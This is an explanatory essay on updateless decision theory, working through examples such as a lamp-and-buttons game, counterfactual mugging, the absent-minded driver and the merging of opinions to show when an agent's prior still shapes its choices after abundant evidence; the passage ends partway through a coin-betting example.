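# Which choices of an updateless agent still depend on its prior after abundant evidence

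## Updateless agents, priors and plans

An updateless agent chooses a complete plan of action using the beliefs it held before observing anything, then does whatever that plan prescribes for the situation it is in. An ordinary Bayesian agent instead revises its probabilities as observations come in and chooses each action using the revised ones. The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed the updateless approach, now called updateless decision theory (UDT), in 2009 on the internet forum LessWrong.

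In many problems the two kinds of agent act identically, and enough shared evidence brings agents with different priors close together, as in Bayesian statistics. But when somebody predicts what the agent would do in circumstances that never arise, an updateless agent's prior can still determine its actions however much it learns.

### A lamp and two buttons

A small game can illustrate the terms. A machine has a lamp, a red button and a blue button, with $10 behind one of the buttons. The lamp lights up red or blue, and its colour matches the button with the money 80% of the time, whichever button that is. The agent sees the lamp, presses one button, and keeps the $10 if it was behind that button. Before the lamp lights up, the agent assigns probability 0.6 to the money being behind the red button.

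A history is the sequence of the agent's observations and actions up to a choice. This game has only two histories, "lamp red" and "lamp blue". If the lamp lit up again after the first press and the agent could press again, there would also be eight longer histories, each with a first colour, a first press and a second colour.

A policy, or plan, is a rule that assigns an action to every history. With two histories and two buttons, there are four policies. The two-round version has ten histories, so it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines a policy as a map from observations to actions. This definition is equivalent because the paper counts everything the agent remembers as part of its current observation.

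The prior is the probability distribution the agent holds before any observation. It covers the lamp as well as the money, so here it spreads over four cases:

- money behind red, lamp red: 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48
- money behind red, lamp blue: 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12
- money behind blue, lamp red: 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08
- money behind blue, lamp blue: 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32

A policy's expected utility is the average of its utility in each case, weighted by that case's probability. If each dollar is worth one unit of utility, the four policies compare as follows.

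| Policy | Probability of winning | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Press the lamp's colour | 0.48 + 0.32 | $8 |
| Always press red | 0.48 + 0.12 | $6 |
| Always press blue | 0.08 + 0.32 | $4 |
| Press the other colour | 0.08 + 0.12 | $2 |

Pressing the lamp's colour is therefore ex ante optimal, meaning that it has the highest expected utility under the prior. An updateless agent follows the ex ante optimal policy at every history, so here it always presses the colour the lamp shows.

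At each history, an updating agent instead picks the action with the highest expected utility under its posterior, which is the prior conditioned on the history so far. When the lamp shows red, the probability that the money is behind red rises from 0.6 to 0.48/0.56, or about 0.86, so pressing red is worth $8.57 and pressing blue $1.43. When the lamp shows blue, the probability that the money is behind blue is 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73, so pressing blue is better. The updating agent therefore presses the same buttons as the updateless one, as it generally will when nothing the agent does on one colour affects what it can win on the other.

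### From single outputs to whole plans

Dai's original post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, describes decisions from the standpoint of an AI's decision algorithm, S. S has access to its own source code and must return an output for an input X, a string of bits containing all its memories and sensory data (in the terms used above, a history). Dai treats the world as a computer program that calls S as a subroutine. Choosing an output for X therefore determines what every call with input X returns, and it also affects any program whose behaviour depends logically on S, such as one that predicts S. If S is unsure what the world is like, it considers a list of possible programs. It estimates how all those programs would run for each possible output, and returns the output with the highest expected utility over the entire list.

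This procedure never conditions on X. If a program on the list never calls S with input X and does not depend on the output in any other way, every possible output gives the same result in that program, so the algorithm can leave the program out of the comparison. Dai points out that the algorithm does not need to set the program's probability to zero and rescale the others. An updating agent drops a possibility when the evidence has ruled it out, whereas Dai's algorithm may drop it only when the choice at hand makes no difference there. The two tests usually remove the same possibilities, but Dai's algorithm keeps a possibility that the evidence has excluded if the choice still affects it.

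The 2009 version optimised the response to one input at a time, so an agent using it can fail to coordinate with itself. Dai corrected this flaw in 2010. Demski and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which an agent chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second round. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for a mixture. An agent that thinks its other choice is 80% likely to be red will value red at 0.8 × $5 = $4 and green at 0.2 × $10 = $2, so it presses red. If it reasons the same way in both rounds, it gets only $5.

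The corrected version, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole mapping from inputs to outputs at once. In the notation of McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, the expected utility of a mapping f is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over every way E that the possible worlds might unfold, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f, and U(E) is the utility of E. The agent finds the mapping f* with the highest total and, on receiving input X, returns f*(X). The input plays no part in the choice of f*. It serves only to look up the answer. In the button game this agent compares "green, green" with "red, red" directly and takes the $10. "Updateless agent" will always mean an agent of this later kind.

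The idea of choosing policies and the case for it both predate Dai. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, trace the idea to the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued in 1994 for making decisions by selecting a global policy. They also note that Christopher Meacham published a procedure similar to Dai's in 2010.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that UDT, which plans everything in advance, only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee every situation. This condition holds in a Bayesian setting where the prior already contains all the possibilities. Demski's essay *coherent care* counts the need for a prior as a disadvantage of the theory. Causal and evidential decision theory, the two standard accounts of rational choice, can recommend an action from the agent's present beliefs, preferences and options (plus, for the causal theory, some information about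 what causes what). An updateless agent must also have kept the beliefs it started with, or be able to reconstruct them.

### Updateless agents still use evidence

An updateless agent responds to what it sees, although its name can suggest otherwise. In the lamp game, "press red on a red light, blue on a blue light" is a single fixed policy, and the button an agent presses under it always depends on the light. What the agent sees does not change the probabilities it uses to compare policies. One reader of an early discussion on LessWrong took the essence of the theory to be that an agent fixes its policy now and never updates it, and found this obviously wrong. Another correctly replied that an updateless agent can still do different things in different circumstances.

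Dai makes the same point with an urn containing five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent must state the probability that the next ball will be red, and it earns a logarithmic score, which rewards giving high probability to what then happens. An algorithm that searches for the best rule over all the orders in which the balls could come out will choose the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left. This probability starts at 0.5, then falls to 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. A Bayesian would reach exactly the same numbers by updating, although the algorithm has only searched for a good rule. Soares and Fallenstein state more generally that an agent that selects policies can always act as if it were conditioning on its observations, because "condition on everything" is one of its available policies.

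Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose then unpublished work on decision theory had prompted Dai's post, pressed this point in a later exchange with the researcher Martín Soto, who had described updateless agents as scared of learning more. Yudkowsky thought this misdescribed the theory. He argued that, for an updateless agent, learning just is responding to new information as its past self would have wanted in that branch, where a branch is one of the courses that observations could take. The response may differ from what would be best for an agent that cared only about that branch. But the agent never has a reason to stay ignorant unless another agent goes out of its way to punish it for learning something.

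Soto agreed with the definition and conceded that the talk of fear had been something of a caricature. As Soto restated the point, an updateless agent decides beforehand whether a later action should depend on a later piece of information. It will often decide that it should, but sometimes it will decide otherwise, for instance because a rival could exploit an action that varied with the rival's own moves. Soto still worried about how the agent makes this decision. No rule independent of the agent's beliefs determines when an action should depend on a fact, so agents with different priors will decide differently, and they must decide before they see the evidence. Yudkowsky's reply to the charge of ignorance is sound, but it doesn't resolve this worry, because an agent can learn everything there is to learn and still use the knowledge in a way that only its prior explains.

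### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example of a disagreement between the two kinds of agent is *Counterfactual Mugging*, a thought experiment Vladimir Nesov published in 2009. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts choices perfectly and never lies, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The agent hears of the game only after the toss, so it could not bind itself by a contract beforehand, and it will never meet Omega again.

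When the coin has landed tails and Omega asks for the money, an updating agent refuses, but an updateless agent pays if its prior gave each side probability one half.

That condition on the prior is part of the problem, because the story opens with a coin that has already landed. As Demski remarks in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, anyone who wants to apply UDT to it must first construct a prior on which the coin could have landed either way. Published versions of the problem vary. In Dai's program for it, Omega asks for the money on heads. Demski and colleagues also use heads, but lower the sums to $10 and $100.

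### Settled beliefs and settled behaviour

Whether evidence makes different agents' beliefs converge is a separate question from whether it makes their behaviour converge.

In the lamp game, it does both. Suppose the lamp lights up many times before the agent has to press, and each light independently matches the money with probability 0.8. Each blue light then divides the odds on red by four, and each red light multiplies them by four. Suppose also that one agent has a prior of 0.6 on red and another has a prior of 0.9. After a single blue light, the first agent's odds on red are 3 to 8, so it presses blue, while the second agent's are 9 to 4, so it presses red. Once blue lights outnumber red ones by ten, both agents give red a probability below one in 100,000, and both press blue.

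Behaviour can also converge well before beliefs do. After a single red light, the two agents put the probability of red at about 0.86 and 0.97, but both press the same button.

Two updateless agents can come to hold the same beliefs about a coin toss and still act differently because their priors differed. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a version of Nesov's problem in which Omega returns every week to ask for $100 because the same coin toss landed tails. Had it landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 for every week in which it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. An updateless agent with an even prior over the toss pays every week, forever, even though it has known the result since the first week. When the stakes simply add up, repeating the choice doesn't change whether paying is worthwhile. An updateless agent whose prior gave heads one chance in a thousand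 refuses every week. Both agents are certain that the coin landed tails, and no further evidence about it will bring their actions into line.

An updateless agent may face both lamp problems and Omega problems during its life, and it uses a single prior to choose all its plans. Which of its choices still depend on that prior after abundant evidence?

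## When advance planning and updating prescribe the same actions

In the lamp game, planning in advance and updating lead the agent to press the same button. Soares and Fallenstein note that the two methods often coincide because conditioning on observations is usually the best policy. A short theorem, with versions in statistics, game theory and AI research, gives conditions under which they agree. Each of its premises excludes a kind of problem in which the two methods can disagree.

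### One observation and one action

Suppose that an agent makes one observation o and then takes one action. Its utility u(s, a) depends on the unknown state of the world s and on the action a. If a policy π prescribes the action π(o) after o, sorting the cases by observation turns its expected utility into a sum:

EU(π) = Σ P(o) · E[u(s, π(o)) | o]

Here P(o) is the prior probability of observing o, and E[ · | o] is an average taken with the posterior after o.

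The term for o depends on the policy only through the action π(o), so the agent can maximize the total by maximizing each term separately. For the term belonging to o, this means choosing the action a with the highest E[u(s, a) | o], because multiplying by the positive factor P(o) doesn't change how the actions rank. An updating agent that sees o chooses the same action. A policy is therefore ex ante optimal if and only if, at every observation with positive probability, it prescribes an action that is best under the posterior.

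When two actions tie for best at an observation, several policies are ex ante optimal, so an updateless agent and an updating agent may act differently without either doing worse. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), an optimal agent may likewise break such ties arbitrarily.

For a worked example, take the walk in the Lake District that Huntley and Troffaes (2011) use in *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence*. A walker must decide whether to take a waterproof. With it, the walk is worth 10 in rain and 15 in dry weather. Without it, the walk is worth 5 in rain and 20 in dry weather. The walker can also buy a newspaper with a forecast, which lowers every payoff by 1. Huntley and Troffaes leave out probabilities, so suppose that the walker's prior for rain is 0.4, and that the newspaper forecasts rain before 90% of rainy days and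 20% of dry ones. The four cases then have these prior probabilities:

| | Forecast: rain | Forecast: dry |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Dry weather | 0.12 | 0.48 |

Suppose first that the walker already has the newspaper. A walker who plans before reading it compares four policies.

| Policy | From "rain" forecasts | From "dry" forecasts | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the waterproof only if the forecast is rain | 4.92 | 9.28 | 14.20 |
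| Never take it | 3.72 | 9.28 | 13.00 |
| Always take it | 4.92 | 7.08 | 12.00 |
| Take it only if the forecast is dry | 3.72 | 7.08 | 10.80 |

The entry 4.92, for example, is 0.36 × 9 + 0.12 × 14.

A walker could instead read the forecast first, update on it, and then choose. After a forecast of rain, the probability of rain is 0.36/0.48 = 0.75, so taking the waterproof is worth 10.25 and leaving it 7.75. After a forecast of dry weather, the probability of rain is 0.04/0.52, or about 0.08, so taking it is worth 13.62 and leaving it 17.85. The walker therefore takes the waterproof when the forecast is rain and leaves it when the forecast is dry, which matches the best policy in the table. The planning values differ from these only by the factor P(o), the probability of the forecast: 10.25 × 0.48 is 4.92, and 7.75 × 0.48 is 3.72. If some other forecast left the probability of rain at one half,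 both actions would be worth 11.5, and the walker could do either.

### The statistician's version

Statistics has the same result, stated with losses in place of utilities. A statistician observes data y, takes an action a, such as announcing an estimate, and suffers a loss L(a, θ) that depends on an unknown parameter θ. Statisticians call a policy a decision rule, and its Bayes risk is its average loss over both the data and the parameter, calculated with the prior. Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, proves that when there are finitely many actions, minimising the posterior expected loss separately for each y gives a rule with the lowest Bayes risk. Apart from the use of losses, the proof is the argument above.

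Rougier calls this result astounding because it replaces a search through all functions from data to actions with a series of small problems. With two actions and 20 possible observations, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rules, but the statistician needs to calculate only 40 expected losses. The proof in Evans's *Theory of Statistical Inference* (2026) also covers rules that choose actions at random. Randomising does not help here, because the average of several actions' expected losses cannot be lower than the smallest of them.

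Rougier also shows that the best action after y depends on the experiment only through the likelihood, which is how probable each value of θ makes y. If two experiments give proportional likelihoods for the data the statistician saw, the best action is the same in both, however different their other possible results. The statistician can ignore what the rule prescribes for other data.

Even someone who plans without a prior will find it hard to avoid this pattern. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well for every value of θ and better for some. When θ has finitely many possible values, every admissible rule minimises Bayes risk for some prior, a result that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. In such problems, an updating agent with a suitable prior could therefore follow any admissible rule.

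### Several decisions in a row

Most agents choose more than once, and their early actions affect what they see later. The walker, for instance, reads a forecast only after buying the newspaper. The theorem might therefore seem not to apply to such agents, because it treated P(o) as fixed.

Backward induction handles the difficulty by starting with the last decision. The walker's best action is worth 10.25 after a forecast of rain and 17.85 after a forecast of dry weather. Buying the newspaper is therefore worth 0.48 × 10.25 + 0.52 × 17.85, or 14.20. Without the newspaper, the walker does best to leave the waterproof at home, which is worth 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 20 = 14. So the walker should buy the newspaper. Comparing complete plans before doing anything leads to the same course of action, because every plan that skips the newspaper is worth at most 14.

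To see that this works in general, pick any history h. Let Pr(h | π) be the probability that the agent reaches h if it follows π, and let V(h, π) be its expected utility from then on, given that it has reached h. Then

EU(π) = R + Pr(h | π) · V(h, π),

where R collects everything contributed by courses of events that do not pass through h. Now change the policy only at h and at later histories that continue h. R stays the same, because the courses it covers contain none of the changed actions. Pr(h | π) also stays the same, because the agent gets to h through earlier actions and observations. The change therefore raises EU(π) exactly when it raises V(h, π), provided the agent reaches h with positive probability. It follows that an ex ante optimal policy is still optimal at every history the agent actually reaches. If it were not, the agent could have improved the whole plan by improving that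 part.

For the converse, suppose that the number of decisions is finite. Give each final history its best action under the posterior, then work backwards with the rule

V\*(h) = max over a of Σ P(o | h, a) · V\*(h, a, o),

where (h, a, o) is the history h extended by action a and observation o. After the last decision, V\* is simply the expected utility of the complete history. At each step the agent chooses an action while correctly foreseeing its later choices. No policy can do better from any history onwards, and at the starting point "from here onwards" covers everything. The resulting policy is thus ex ante optimal.

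The walker's purchase makes both histories that include a forecast possible, so it changes Pr(h | π) for each of them. But by the time the walker reads the forecast, the purchase has already been made, and it multiplies the value of taking the waterproof and the value of leaving it by the same number. An action can therefore affect which later histories the agent reaches without changing how the agent's options rank at any of them.

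*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* states the same result for an artificial agent that collects rewards over a fixed lifetime. The policy with the highest expected total reward also has the highest expected remaining reward after any history consistent with that policy, and the step-by-step rule selects the same actions as choosing a whole policy.

The fixed lifetime matters because the agent has to value outcomes the same way throughout. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, contrast a fixed lifetime with a sliding horizon, which always covers the same number of future steps. Suppose an agent cares only about today and tomorrow, and on Tuesday it can take either 1 unit at once or 3 units on Wednesday. On Monday it plans to take the 1 unit, because Wednesday lies beyond its horizon. On Tuesday, having learned nothing new,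 it prefers to wait for the 3. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) cites the economist Robert Strotz's result that if an agent discounts rewards by how far off they are, its plans stay stable only if the discount is geometric, meaning that each step of delay shrinks a reward's value by the same proportion.

### Payoffs and chances that depend on other histories

The proof changed the policy at h and assumed that everything outside h stayed the same. This can fail because of payoffs. Suppose that what the agent gets after observing o also depends on what it would have done after o′. The term for o becomes

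P(o) · E[u(s, π(o), π(o′)) | o],

and the action π(o′) now appears in two terms. The action that is best in the term for o′ may do more harm in the term for o. To find the best policy, the agent has to weigh the two effects against each other, using P(o) and P(o′) as weights. In counterfactual mugging, the decision to pay on tails enters the heads term in this way.

The assumption can also fail because a policy can change the probability of an observation. Soares and Fallenstein describe an AI researcher who has written a computer virus and can predict how a wealthy artificial agent will behave. If the researcher releases the virus, the agent must pay $100 million within a day or lose at least $150 million. The researcher will release it only if quite sure that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying looks better because the agent loses less. But a policy of refusing makes the release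 unlikely. If the probability of being targeted is 1 for an agent that pays and q for an agent that refuses, paying loses $100 million on average and refusing loses q × $150 million. Refusing is the better plan whenever q is below two thirds. The agent can't treat P(o) as a constant here, because the chance of seeing the virus depends on what the policy prescribes for that observation.

In both cases, the action prescribed at one history changes the probability or value of outcomes reached without passing through that history. We call any such dependence a "cross-branch link".

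Standard models of decision-making assume that no such links exist. Everitt and colleagues call these models dualistic, meaning that the agent influences its environment only through its actions and the environment contains no other information about the agent. They consider this accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, but often false for agents in the real world, especially if others can read an agent's source code. Huntley and Troffaes explicitly assume that the agent's uncertainty does not depend on its decision, and do not analyze the case where it does.

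Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, also usually treats the environment as fixed. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites 2021 work by Bell and colleagues on environments whose rewards or transitions depend directly on the policy. In such environments, agents that learn the value of each action may fail to converge to the optimal policy.

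### Forgetting

A policy can assign a different action to each history only if the agent remembers its past. Game theorists allow for forgetting by grouping the histories an agent cannot tell apart into an information set, and a policy must assign the same action to every history in the set. The agent has perfect recall if any two histories in the same information set contain the same sequence of the agent's earlier information sets and actions.

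Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, call a strategy time-consistent if, at every information set the agent reaches, no other way of continuing has a higher expected payoff given its beliefs there. With perfect recall, a strategy is ex ante optimal if and only if it is time-consistent, which is the game-theoretic form of the theorem. They use the example of an absent-minded driver to show how this equivalence can fail without perfect recall.

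The driver sits in a bar, planning the way home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area (worth 0), the second leads home (worth 4), and missing both means a night in a motel (worth 1). The two intersections look alike, and on reaching one, the driver will not remember whether they have already passed the other.

If the driver cannot randomise, the only plans are to exit, which gives 0, and to continue, which gives 1, so continuing is better. But a driver who follows this plan and arrives at an intersection is equally likely to be at either one, so exiting now seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. The driver therefore wants to abandon the plan, despite having learned nothing new, since reaching an intersection was certain.

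Tossing coins doesn't remove the conflict. If the driver continues with probability p at each intersection, the plan is worth 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p². The best value of p is 2/3, which means exiting one time in three, and the plan is then worth 4/3. A driver following it always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two times in three, so on arriving at an intersection the driver gives probability 3/5 to its being the first. With those beliefs, the expected payoff for the rest of the trip is

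0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p),

which is highest at p = 1/3. The driver would now rather exit two times in three. The only time-consistent strategy is to exit with probability 5/9. Judged from the bar, it is worth 32/27, or about 1.19, less than the 1.33 of the best plan.

The proof fails here because the driver's single choice of p applies at both intersections. That choice affects both the payoff from the second intersection and the chance of reaching it, so Pr(h | π) changes with the action. Piccione and Rubinstein observe that standard expected utility theory assumes states are independent of acts, but whether the driver is at the second intersection depends on p.

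They also examine a narrower test, in which the driver considers changing only the present choice and expects to follow the plan at any other intersection. Exiting now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing now is worth 0.6 × (⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1) + 0.4 × 1, which is also 1.6, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that every optimal strategy passes this test, but inferior strategies can pass it too. In the game with red and green buttons described earlier, pressing red twice passes because changing only one press would forfeit the $5.

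Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask whether a similar approach can help an agent that others predict. Their agent suspects that it may be inside a predictor's simulation, much as the driver may be at either intersection. If the predictor's behaviour is a differentiable function of the agent's policy, every ex ante optimal policy passes the narrower test under suitable beliefs. If the behaviour can change discontinuously, there are problems in which no reasonable beliefs of this kind guarantee that result.

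Forgetting what it has observed can also make an agent want to depart from its best plan. In an example from Battigalli's *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall* (1997), an agent can stop and receive 3 units, or play on. If it plays on, it receives 2 units and sees a chance move go left or right, with equal probability. It can then keep the 2 units or give them up to guess the direction, but before guessing it forgets what it saw. A correct guess pays 5 for left and 6 for right, and a wrong guess pays nothing. The best plan is to play on, keep the 2 units after left, and guess "right" after right, which is worth 4 on average. But on seeing left, the agent would like to give up the 2 units and guess "left" for 5.

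Under Piccione and Rubinstein's definition, this makes the best plan time-inconsistent. Battigalli objects that the agent could not carry out its change of mind. When it came to guess, it would have forgotten the direction, so it would assume it had kept to the plan and guess "right". Battigalli therefore requires the agent to expect to follow the plan at any later information set the plan can reach. Every optimal plan passes this revised test, but so does the plan of guessing only after left and always guessing "left", which is worth 3.5. Battigalli's objection convincingly defends the optimal plan, but it does not restore the equivalence, because an agent that checks its choices one by one can still settle for a worse plan.

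The equivalence survives some kinds of forgetting. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that it holds if the agent forgets only its own past actions and remembers everything it has observed. Kline (2005), in *Imperfect recall and the relationships between solution concepts in extensive games*, describes a weaker condition called A-loss recall. Suppose the agent cannot tell two histories apart, although on one of them it made a choice at some information set that it did not make on the other. A-loss recall requires that the agent chose differently on the two histories at some information set they share. An agent that follows a deterministic plan, and knows the plan, can work out which of those choices it made and so rule out one of the histories. In Battigalli's example, knowing the plan does not help because only the chance move distinguishes the two histories. Kline had already shown, in *Minimum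 memory for equivalence between ex ante optimality and time-consistency* (2002), that A-loss recall is enough for the equivalence and that, wherever A-loss recall fails, some assignment of payoffs breaks the equivalence.

Imperfect recall has practical uses. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, mention teams whose members cannot communicate, AI systems that must delete private data, and AI agents whose testers do not want them to know whether they are in a simulation. Finding the ex ante optimal strategy in such problems is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. A leading commercial solver failed on all but tiny instances. Perfect recall allows backward induction, which handles each history only once.

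### Expected utility with a single prior

The theorem also assumes that the agent has one prior and ranks policies by expected utility. Siniscalchi (2010) explains in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity* that Bayesian updating and stable attitudes to risk together ensure that earlier and later judgements agree. Agents that violate Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle generally lose this guarantee. Under this principle, if two options give the same result when some event occurs, the choice between them should not depend on what that result is.

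Siniscalchi illustrates the problem with an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are amber, and the rest are blue or green in unknown proportions. The agent receives 1 unit if the ball drawn is green. Otherwise, the agent learns that the ball is not green and bets on amber or blue, winning 1 unit if it is right. It ranks options by their worst expected payoff over all probability distributions that give amber one third.

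Before the draw, a plan to bet on blue wins if the ball is blue or green, which has probability 2/3 under every distribution. A plan to bet on amber wins if the ball is amber or green, which could have probability as low as 1/3. So the agent plans to bet on blue. When it learns that the ball is not green, it updates every distribution. The probability of amber is now at least 1/3, but the probability of blue may be 0, so the agent bets on amber.

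For each distribution taken separately, the sum over observations still splits as before. But the agent now judges the whole plan by the distribution that is worst for it, and a different distribution may be worse after a particular observation. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, describe this as the difference between two games against a bookie, who picks a distribution before the observation in one game and after it in the other. If the set contains only one distribution, the bookie has no choice to make and the games are the same. With a larger set, advance planning and updating still prescribe the same actions if every observation is possible and the set is "rectangular", which roughly means that it contains every combination of the probabilities it allows for the observation with the probabilities it allows after each observation.

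Planning and updating can prescribe different actions even for an agent with a single prior, if it does not maximise expected utility. In another of Siniscalchi's examples, a number from 1 to 100 is drawn at random, and the agent gets $1 million if it is above 11. Otherwise the agent chooses between $1 million for certain and an option that pays nothing on 1 and $5 million on 2 to 11. Some people would plan to take the certain million, since that guarantees them a million whatever the number, but may prefer to gamble after learning that the number is 11 or less. Their attitude to the gamble depends on what they would have received on the other numbers. An expected-utility maximiser adds up the value of each outcome separately, so the payoffs on those numbers cannot affect the comparison.

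### Histories with probability zero

The theorem does not cover histories that the agent has no chance of reaching under its plan. If P(o) is zero, the term for o is zero whatever the policy prescribes there. The agent's own choices can also make a history unreachable. A walker who plans not to buy the newspaper can include any response to its forecast in the plan without lowering the plan's expected utility. Siniscalchi therefore requires positive probability for one direction of the equivalence, and Battigalli uses the word "plan" only for instructions at information sets that the agent can reach.

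If only the agent's own choices rule a history out, backward induction still determines the best action after it. For example, the walker can calculate the best response to a forecast without intending to read one. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* counts a policy as optimal only if it achieves the highest possible value after every history, including those the policy rules out. If the prior itself gives an observation probability zero, updating doesn't determine what to do after it either, because conditioning on it would mean dividing by zero.

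## Why the prior then stops mattering for behaviour

An updateless agent's prior determines the weight P(h) that a history h has when the agent compares plans, and it helps determine the posterior at h. Without cross-branch links, of these only the posterior affects what the agent does at h, and with enough evidence the prior usually has too little effect on the posterior to change that action.

Bayesians say that a prior "washes out" as evidence comes in. Its influence can fade from beliefs, behaviour or both. In the lamp game, behaviour converged before beliefs did.

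### The weight of a history cancels

The discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* includes an example about an updateless AI that has to learn what is valuable. In rainbow-world, filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 and filling it with puppies is worth nothing. In puppy-world, puppies are worth 90 and rainbows nothing. The AI's prior gives each world probability one half, and the AI sees which world it is in before it acts. Its best plan is to make rainbows if it sees rainbow-world and puppies if it sees puppy-world. This plan has an expected value of 95, compared with 50 for always making rainbows and 45 for always making puppies, so the AI follows it.

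Now suppose the prior gives rainbow-world a probability of 0.999. Always making rainbows is worth 99.9, and matching the world is worth 99.99. The AI is almost certain it will never see puppy-world, but its instruction for puppy-world only affects what happens there, and 0.001 × 90 is still more than 0.001 × 0. The AI therefore chooses the same plan under every prior that leaves both worlds possible.

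As in the earlier proof, the same weight P(h) multiplies the value of every action at h. Two agents with the same posterior at h will therefore choose the same action there, unless two actions tie, even if they disagree enormously about how likely they were to reach h.

### Prior odds and the likelihood ratio

In the rainbow example, one observation settles everything. Most observations leave some doubt, so the posterior still depends on the prior. For two hypotheses A and B, Bayes' rule gives

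P(A | h) / P(B | h) = P(A) / P(B) × P(h | A) / P(h | B).

The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the two hypotheses made the history.

A history also contains the agent's own actions, but these cancel in the likelihood ratio. The policy sets each action's probability based on the history so far, so that probability is the same whether A or B is true. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, applies this to the choice of when to stop collecting data. The stopping rule contributes the same factor to the likelihood of every hypothesis, so it does not affect which final decision is best.

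Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.7 or 0.3. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.7 by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each tail multiplies them by 3/7. A head and a tail cancel out, so the evidence affects the odds only through the number of heads minus the number of tails, or "net heads". After k net heads, the odds on 0.7 are the prior odds times (7/3)ᵏ. The prior odds are fixed, while (7/3)ᵏ can grow without limit.

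### When beliefs converge

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, a book first published in 1954, proves that the likelihood ratio will almost certainly grow in this way under two conditions. Savage assumes that one of several hypotheses is true and that, given any one of them, the observations are independent and all have the same distribution. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then a sum with one term for each observation. If A is true, the average term is

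I = Σ P(x | A) · log [P(x | A) / P(x | B)],

where the sum runs over the possible observations x. This average is positive unless A and B give every observation the same probability. By the law of large numbers, the sum after n observations is therefore close to nI, and the probability that the likelihood ratio exceeds any chosen bound approaches one. For the coin, I is about 0.34 in natural logarithms, so a typical toss multiplies the odds on the true hypothesis by about 1.4.

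The true hypothesis must have a prior probability above zero, because multiplying zero by a likelihood ratio leaves it at zero. Its rivals must also make different predictions, since otherwise the observations would not favour it over them. When both conditions hold, Savage concludes that a person who sees enough relevant data is almost certain to become highly convinced of the truth, and knows this in advance.

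How much data is enough depends on the prior. Savage notes that any programme of observation fixed beforehand is unlikely to bring certain pairs of opinions close together, even though neither opinion is extreme in any precise sense. But the amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the prior odds against a hypothesis. An agent that starts with odds of 1:99 on 0.7 needs six net heads before it considers 0.7 more likely, and an agent that starts at one to a billion needs 25.

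In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general theorem, which doesn't require independent observations or a list of hypotheses. If two agents watch the same endless sequence, and their priors assign probability zero to the same events, then each agent is certain that after some finite number of observations, their probabilities for all future events will differ by at most the same small amount, and will stay that close.

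Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, sum up the condition as agreement on what events are possible. The agreement must extend to events that involve the whole infinite sequence. In an example from *Understanding the merging of opinions with increasing information*, Ann is sure that a coin lands heads two times in three and Bob is sure that it is fair. Both consider every finite run of heads and tails possible, but each rules out the long-run frequency that the other expects, and no number of tosses changes either one's mind. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that the theorem's condition is essentially necessary for merging.

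Sometimes only one of two agents rules out possibilities that the other allows. In an exercise from QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions*, one agent spreads its prior evenly over all possible biases of a coin, while the other spreads its prior only over biases below one half. If the true bias is below one half, their opinions merge. If it is above, the first agent learns this but the second never can, so their opinions end up as far apart as possible.

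Two agents can agree and still both be wrong. For an agent's forecasts to merge with the truth, its prior must give positive probability to every event whose true probability is positive. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that a prior that averages over many hypotheses meets this condition if it gives the true one positive weight.

The theorem also covers only what the agents will observe. A reader of the post about Ann and Bob imagined a third person, Charlie, who reports a long series of tosses, all heads. The coin may always land heads, or it may be fair and Charlie may be hiding the tails. Agents who disagree about which is more likely will keep disagreeing, even though they come to make the same predictions about Charlie's reports.

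### Acting alike before believing alike

Suppose two updateless agents must each bet $1 at even money on heads or tails before every toss of the coin, which lands heads with probability either 0.7 or 0.3. The first agent's prior odds on 0.7 are 1:1, and the second's are 1:99. An agent that gives 0.7 a probability of q expects heads with probability 0.3 + 0.4q, so heads is the better bet whenever q is above one half.

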